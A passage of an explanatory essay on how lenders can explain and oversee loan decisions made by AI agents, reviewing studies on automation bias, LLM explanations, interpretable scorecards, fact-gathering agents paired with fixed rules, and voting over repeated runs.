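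Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not reduce this bias much. Belton and colleagues warned all their participants that the algorithm could make errors, yet between 49% and 69% of each group accepted the refusal that ignored the high income.

The power to overrule the agent also depends on working conditions. An officer who has five minutes per file, or who has to justify reversing a decision but not agreeing with it, will probably reverse few decisions. Running the agent again is no substitute for a review, because the new result may differ by chance and the agent will still rely on any error in the credit record.

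### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Before language models, researchers mostly tested explanations that listed important factors or highlighted inputs. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that such explanations often didn't improve decisions more than showing the AI's prediction alone did. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right.

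Recent experiments with text from language models have had more mixed results. Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from AI answers, half of which were wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked five groups of 25 people to judge answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most participants. Half of these answers were also wrong.

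| Study | Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
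| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Palod and colleagues | Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In both studies, one-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right answers. This helps a reader who wants as many correct answers as possible, but not a loan officer whose job is to catch the agent's errors.

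Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this, because the chain of thought produced an equally large difference. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 320 people predicted incomes or students' exam results. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (partial η² = 0.009) and a small effect on how often people followed the AI (partial η² = 0.03, or about 3% of the variation not due to other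 factors). An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase in following the AI came from cases where it was wrong.

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer correctly answered 27.5% of the questions the AI got wrong. With an explanation by ChatGPT-5, this rose to 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. But in a separate experiment with 100 people solving visual puzzles, adding explanations to the AI's answers didn't improve accuracy.

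The difference may arise because readers can check a verbal argument against the question but can't easily check a description of a visual pattern. Links to sources may have helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment for a similar reason, although people clicked on them only about 28% of the time. Each factual statement in an explanation for a loan officer should therefore link to its source document. Even then, officers may miss more errors than these participants did. The AI was wrong in roughly a quarter to a half of the cases in these experiments, and an officer who sees one mistaken refusal in 50 has less reason to stay alert.

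### Arguments for the officer, causes for the applicant

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in their position paper that a model's self-explanations are useful because they surface assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives, not because they reveal how the model reached its decision. On this view, people should evaluate them as arguments. This suits the loan officer, who can judge whether €18,000 of debt is a good reason for refusal even if it wasn't the agent's real reason.

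It suits the applicant less well. Someone who pays off a debt because of the letter needs the debt to have affected the agent's decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their paper proposes a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

The paper also warns that a language model turning a sound attribution into prose can distort it by overinterpreting the numbers, omitting something or inventing a cause. Suppose the lender's tests attribute a 0.35 share of the refusal probability to debt. A model might write that "the applicant's debt makes repayment unlikely", a claim about the applicant that the tests did not examine. The paper recommends restrictive prompts, a fixed output structure and a separate check of the text.

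Another safeguard is to withhold doubtful explanations. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a diabetes system that shows a language model's explanation only when that model agrees with a conventional classifier. The two agreed in 82% of cases. Withholding the explanation avoids a confusing message, but in a similar lending system, a loan officer would learn more from seeing the disagreement, because the files on which the models disagree most need careful review.

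The lender could have the officer read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the agent's. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. Confidence in their first decision may protect officers from the agent's errors, but it could also make them ignore good advice.

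### Measuring whether an explanation works

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes utility, whether an explanation helps its reader achieve a goal, from faithfulness and plausibility. Reader satisfaction is a poor measure of utility. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people most often rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83%, against 56.5% for the chain of thought), even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards.

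To test officers, the lender can mix constructed files with known errors into the review queue and count how many errors the officers catch. It also has to count how often they reverse sound decisions, since an officer who reversed everything would catch every error. If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 46% to 72%, so a small difference between two designs could easily be due to chance.

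Many appeals can succeed while most errors go uncorrected. Suppose an audit of 1,000 loan refusals finds 100 that rested on false data. Thirty of the applicants appealed and 15 won, all of them among those 100. Half the appeals succeeded, but 85 of the 100 errors still stand. The lender should therefore report the share of known errors that appeals corrected, and find out whether the applicants who did not appeal had understood that they could.

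The lender can measure understanding by asking a sample of applicants where the debt figure came from, what they could do if it was wrong, and whether halving the debt would guarantee approval. An applicant who answers yes to the last question has misunderstood the notice, even if they found it clear.

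## Deciding whether an agent should make the decision at all

Even if every applicant understands the notice, the lender may have to admit in it that another run of the agent would have approved the loan. To avoid this, the lender has to change how it decides. It could replace the agent with a model that people can read, or keep the agent for gathering facts and leave the decision to a fixed rule. It could also have the agent decide several times and follow the majority.

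### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations shouldn't use opaque models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, even if they try to explain them. An explanation that matched the model exactly could replace it. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of those. Rudin wants organisations to use models that people can understand as they stand, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points.

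American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one.

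Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would leave very few opaque models in use for these decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies would earn less from them.

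Whether the lender would lose accuracy depends on its data. Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference applies mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of incomes and debts. Even for data of this kind, the evidence on credit is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used Taiwanese credit card data to compare a scorecard with boosted trees, an opaque method that combines hundreds of small decision trees. Given one customer who defaulted and one who didn't, the scorecard ranked the defaulter as riskier about 72% of the time and the boosted trees about 78%.

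A hybrid that added an opaque correction to the scorecard closed this gap. But when the models used East African survey data to predict who had a bank account, the share of predictions in which the opaque part weighed heavily was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people. A lender that adopted such a hybrid might give its weakest explanations to the people with the thinnest credit records.

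Milder restrictions reduce performance less. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, constrained boosted trees to match common sense, for example so that higher debt could never lower the predicted risk. Across five credit datasets, this reduced the same ranking measure by at most about 2.9%, and usually by less than 0.2% on the large ones. Such a model is easier to defend, but nobody can read it from beginning to end.

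Results outside credit vary just as much. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards, scored 0.70 on one dataset against 0.72 for boosted trees, but 0.48 against 0.94 on another. A plain decision tree reached 0.84 on the second dataset, so much of the loss came from choosing the wrong readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no stable ranking of readable methods for yes-or-no predictions. It describes an earlier comparison, *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), as strong evidence against a general trade-off. That comparison focused on models that add up a separate curve for each input.

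None of these studies tested an agent, so a lender that believes its agent predicts repayment better than a scorecard would have to show this on its own past loans, much as Rudin's weaker proposal requires.

If the agent really is more accurate, there is a serious objection to giving it up. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. In lending, a less accurate scorecard would refuse more people who would have repaid. Readable models also have a flaw, which *No silver bullet* points out: reasons read off them by hand can include irrelevant conditions. For example, a decision tree might check an applicant's employment and then their debt, even though that debt would lead to refusal whatever their employment. Software can find and remove the irrelevant condition,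 which is much easier than explaining an agent.

### The agent gathers facts and a rule decides

A scorecard can't read payslips or bank statements. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a division of labour called "Model as Sensor", in which a language model turns documents into proposed facts and fixed rules decide which facts count and what follows from them. Some financial institutions have tried giving language models similarly limited roles. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a system at the German central bank that checks whether securities meet set criteria and is designed to favour sending ambiguous documents to a person. A prototype at Erste Bank compares corporate loan applications with the bank's lending policies and flags exceptions and missing information, according to *LLM-Based Policy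 Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026).

For the refused loan, the lender might use this invented scorecard, which approves applications with at least 25 points:

| Fact | Who obtains it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €2,900 a month | Agent, from the payslips | 35 |
| 14 months in current job | Agent, from the payslips | 10 |
| Permanent contract | Agent, from the payslips | 15 |
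| Debt of €18,000 | Ordinary software, from the credit bureau | −30 |
| Total | | 30 |

The decision can still vary under a fixed rule, because the agent may report different facts in different runs. Suppose the word "temporary" on the old payslip leads it to record a temporary contract in 3 of 20 runs. A temporary contract earns no points, so the total falls to 15 and the lender refuses the loan. Two randomly chosen runs would still give different decisions 27% of the time, compared with 44% when the agent decided alone.

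These refusals are much easier to explain. The lender can write that it recorded the contract as temporary, and that it would have approved the loan if the contract had been permanent. An applicant with a permanent contract can send a copy and get the loan. The explanation is exact because it only has to cover the rule, and the applicant can check the recorded fact without knowing why the agent misread the payslip.

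Tests on other documents suggest that the facts an agent gathers can vary considerably between runs. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments twice, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The two runs scored 78% on a measure of overlap, compared with 88% for two human experts. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put 44 questions about a paper to a model eight times. The answers had an average similarity of 0.92 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, but only 0.55 for questions that required a justification. The lender should therefore ask the agent what the contract's start date is rather than whether the job is secure.

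An agent may also omit relevant facts. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that only seven of ten extractions included a limitation someone had mentioned in an interview, although the researchers varied the temperature between runs. If an agent might overlook a document like this, the lender should decide in advance which facts the agent must find, and treat a missing one as unknown, not as zero.

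Handschuh and colleagues suggest asking several models, or one model several times. Their rules accept a reading that a majority shares, record the size of the majority, and pass the question on if there is no majority. With a 15% chance of misreading the contract, a majority of three independent readings would be wrong about 6% of the time. A stricter lender could accept a reading only when all three agree. All three would be wrong only 0.3% of the time, but they would disagree 38% of the time. An employee would then have to ask the applicant for the contract. Neither approach would detect a mistake that the model makes in every reading.

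Splitting the work between a model and rules doesn't always improve accuracy. Handschuh and colleagues tested constructed interviews in which a decision depended on up to 96 questions. The split was right in all 770 runs. A model applying the rules by itself was right in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. With 48 or fewer questions, though, a reasoning model by itself did about as well as the split. A lender with a dozen criteria would therefore adopt the split mainly to get decisions it can explain.

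Using rules can also reduce accuracy. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) compared methods of deciding whether insurance covers a medical procedure. The rule-based system was right 87% of the time and cost $22 for 11,000 procedure codes, while the model o3 was right 94% of the time and cost $9,680. A fixed rule also ignores whatever its designers left out, such as the applicant's savings. A fair rule may be too hard to write for some decisions, such as whether to give a borrower who has fallen ill a break from repayments.

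### A vote over several runs

Voting lets the lender keep an agent that can consider anything in the file. It works well when the agent already leans clearly one way, but helps least in the closest cases, where chance has the most influence on the outcome. If the agent refuses a loan in 70% of runs, a majority vote over 21 runs would approve it only about 3% of the time, compared with 16% for a vote over five runs. If the agent refuses in 55% of runs, a vote over 21 runs would still approve the loan 32% of the time.

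It also can't correct a mistake that the agent makes in every run. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 68 cases under an invented law with exceptions to exceptions. It failed seven, and when they ran those seven ten more times each, all 70 answers were wrong. A month later, the model offered under the same name got most of them right, though no change had been announced. Simpson and colleagues sell a rule engine, which scored perfectly, as expected, because it contained the rules being tested. Their commercial interest is a reason to be careful with their broader comparison, but it doesn't account for the repeated errors.

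Even a stable majority may have no majority reason. Suppose the lender runs the agent five times:

| Run | Debt | Job history | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too high | Acceptable | Refuse |
| 2 | Too high | Acceptable | Refuse |
| 3 | Acceptable | Too short | Refuse |
| 4 | Acceptable | Too short | Refuse |
| 5 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Approve |

Four of the five runs end in refusal, but three rate the debt acceptable and three rate the job history acceptable. If the lender had taken a vote on each reason, it would have approved the loan. Courts with several judges face the same problem. The lender has to choose in advance between voting on decisions and voting on reasons, and neither choice is obviously right. If it votes on decisions, an honest letter would state that two runs rated the debt unacceptable and two rated the job history unacceptable. The applicant might reasonably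 ask why the same system gave different results for the same application.

Voting on reasons is easier to defend, because the lender can state which objections won a majority and what the decision would have been without them. It also brings the lender close to using a fixed rule, since someone has to list the possible reasons and decide how they combine.

### How much explanation is it fair to ask for?

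People can't fully explain their own decisions either. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by lawyers at an American firm, asks whether a loan officer knows how much their general view of the economy contributed to refusing a loan. The post separates five things one might explain: the process, the system's design, the data, the model's inner workings and the main reasons for a decision. It concludes that for most decisions by generative AI, organisations can already meet the standard of explanation people expect of a human decision-maker.

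They are right that American credit law asks only for the main reasons, but they also write that a language model's account of its own answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". When they compare the machine with human recruiters, they suppose that it could name the two factors that weighed most. Whether anyone can identify those factors for an agent is the point in dispute. A lender can often find them by changing the file and running the agent again, so the agent's decisions may be explainable to the same standard as a human's, but the lender has to do that work. Nobody can rerun a human officer this way, so it is fair to ask more of an agent's operator.

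Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, set a different standard. They argue that a system is explainable if people can act on it and rely on what follows, and illustrate this with an invented clinic that uses a score to decide which patients with chest pain see a heart specialist the same day:

s = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear other cause).

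A patient qualifies with a score of at least 2. One patient has an abnormal ECG, is over 65 and is waiting for the result of a test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. These entries give a score of 1.5. When the troponin result comes back raised, a nurse updates that entry, the score rises to 2.5 and the patient qualifies. The clinic later adds a chatbot. A doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

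The lender's agent fails this test because halving the debt changes only the odds of approval. The scorecard passes because correcting a fact has a known effect, even though an agent supplies some of the facts. Pafla and colleagues allow for such designs. They see systems with records that people can edit as a promising direction, and they reject the reading "linear good, LLM bad".

A decision can be wrong even when a factor's effect on it is determinate. The clinic's score treats a missing test result like a normal one, which could delay care for a patient who needs it. The paper itself warns that fixed categories can come to be treated as facts that govern people. Knowing the effect also doesn't always help applicants, who may be unable to make the change needed. Cardiff University gives the example of a mortgage that requires twice the down payment. Knowing this is little help to most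 people, though some could get the money with a phone call. Still, the clinic's staff can see the fault in their score and correct it, which is harder with a chatbot that weighs everything together.

Others would put less effort into explaining single decisions and more into testing, audits and holding organisations responsible for the process. Bordt and colleagues, for instance, advise examiners to test decisions directly. Audits can reveal that an agent treats women worse than men or reverses itself in a third of cases, which a letter explaining one decision cannot show. They also detect unannounced changes of model like the one Simpson and colleagues encountered.

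An audit doesn't help the individual much, though. Even if 99% of the debt figures are correct, an applicant whose figure is false still needs to know that the lender relied on it. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* treats an explanation of the rationale as key to challenging an outcome. European and American law also gives refused applicants rights to information about their own case, and an audit report doesn't satisfy those rights. Accountability for the process can replace individual explanations only where little is at stake for each person and mistakes are easy to undo.

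### Matching the arrangement to the decision

The table below combines these arguments, and no single source proposes it. One of its thresholds comes from *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), which treats a request as a close call if the model approves it in 25% to 75% of runs. The loan file, approved in 30% of runs, is a close call. Low variation never justifies leaving a high-stakes decision to the agent, because an agent can be consistently wrong.

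| Decision | Stakes | Can the organisation undo it? | Measured variation | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting customer emails by urgency | Low | Easily | Any | The agent decides, and the organisation audits samples |
| Refund of €20 | Low | Easily | Runs nearly always agree | The agent decides within a fixed limit |
| Refund of €20 | Low | Easily | Runs often disagree | A fixed rule decides, so that customers in the same position get the same answer |
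| Loan that depends only on figures in a table | High | Partly | None, as no agent takes part | A scorecard decides, and the applicant can ask for a human review |
| Loan that depends on documents | High | Partly | Runs report the same facts | The agent gathers the facts, a rule decides, and the applicant can correct the facts |
| Loan that depends on documents | High | Partly | Runs report different facts | The applicant or a loan officer settles the disputed fact before the rule decides |
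| Break from repayments after an illness | High | Partly | Approval in under 25% or over 75% of runs | An officer forms a view first, then sees the agent's recommendation and decides |
| Break from repayments after an illness | High | Partly | Approval in 25% to 75% of runs | An officer decides, and the agent only sets out arguments for both sides |
| Repossession of a home | Very high | Hardly | Any | A person decides, and the agent only finds documents |
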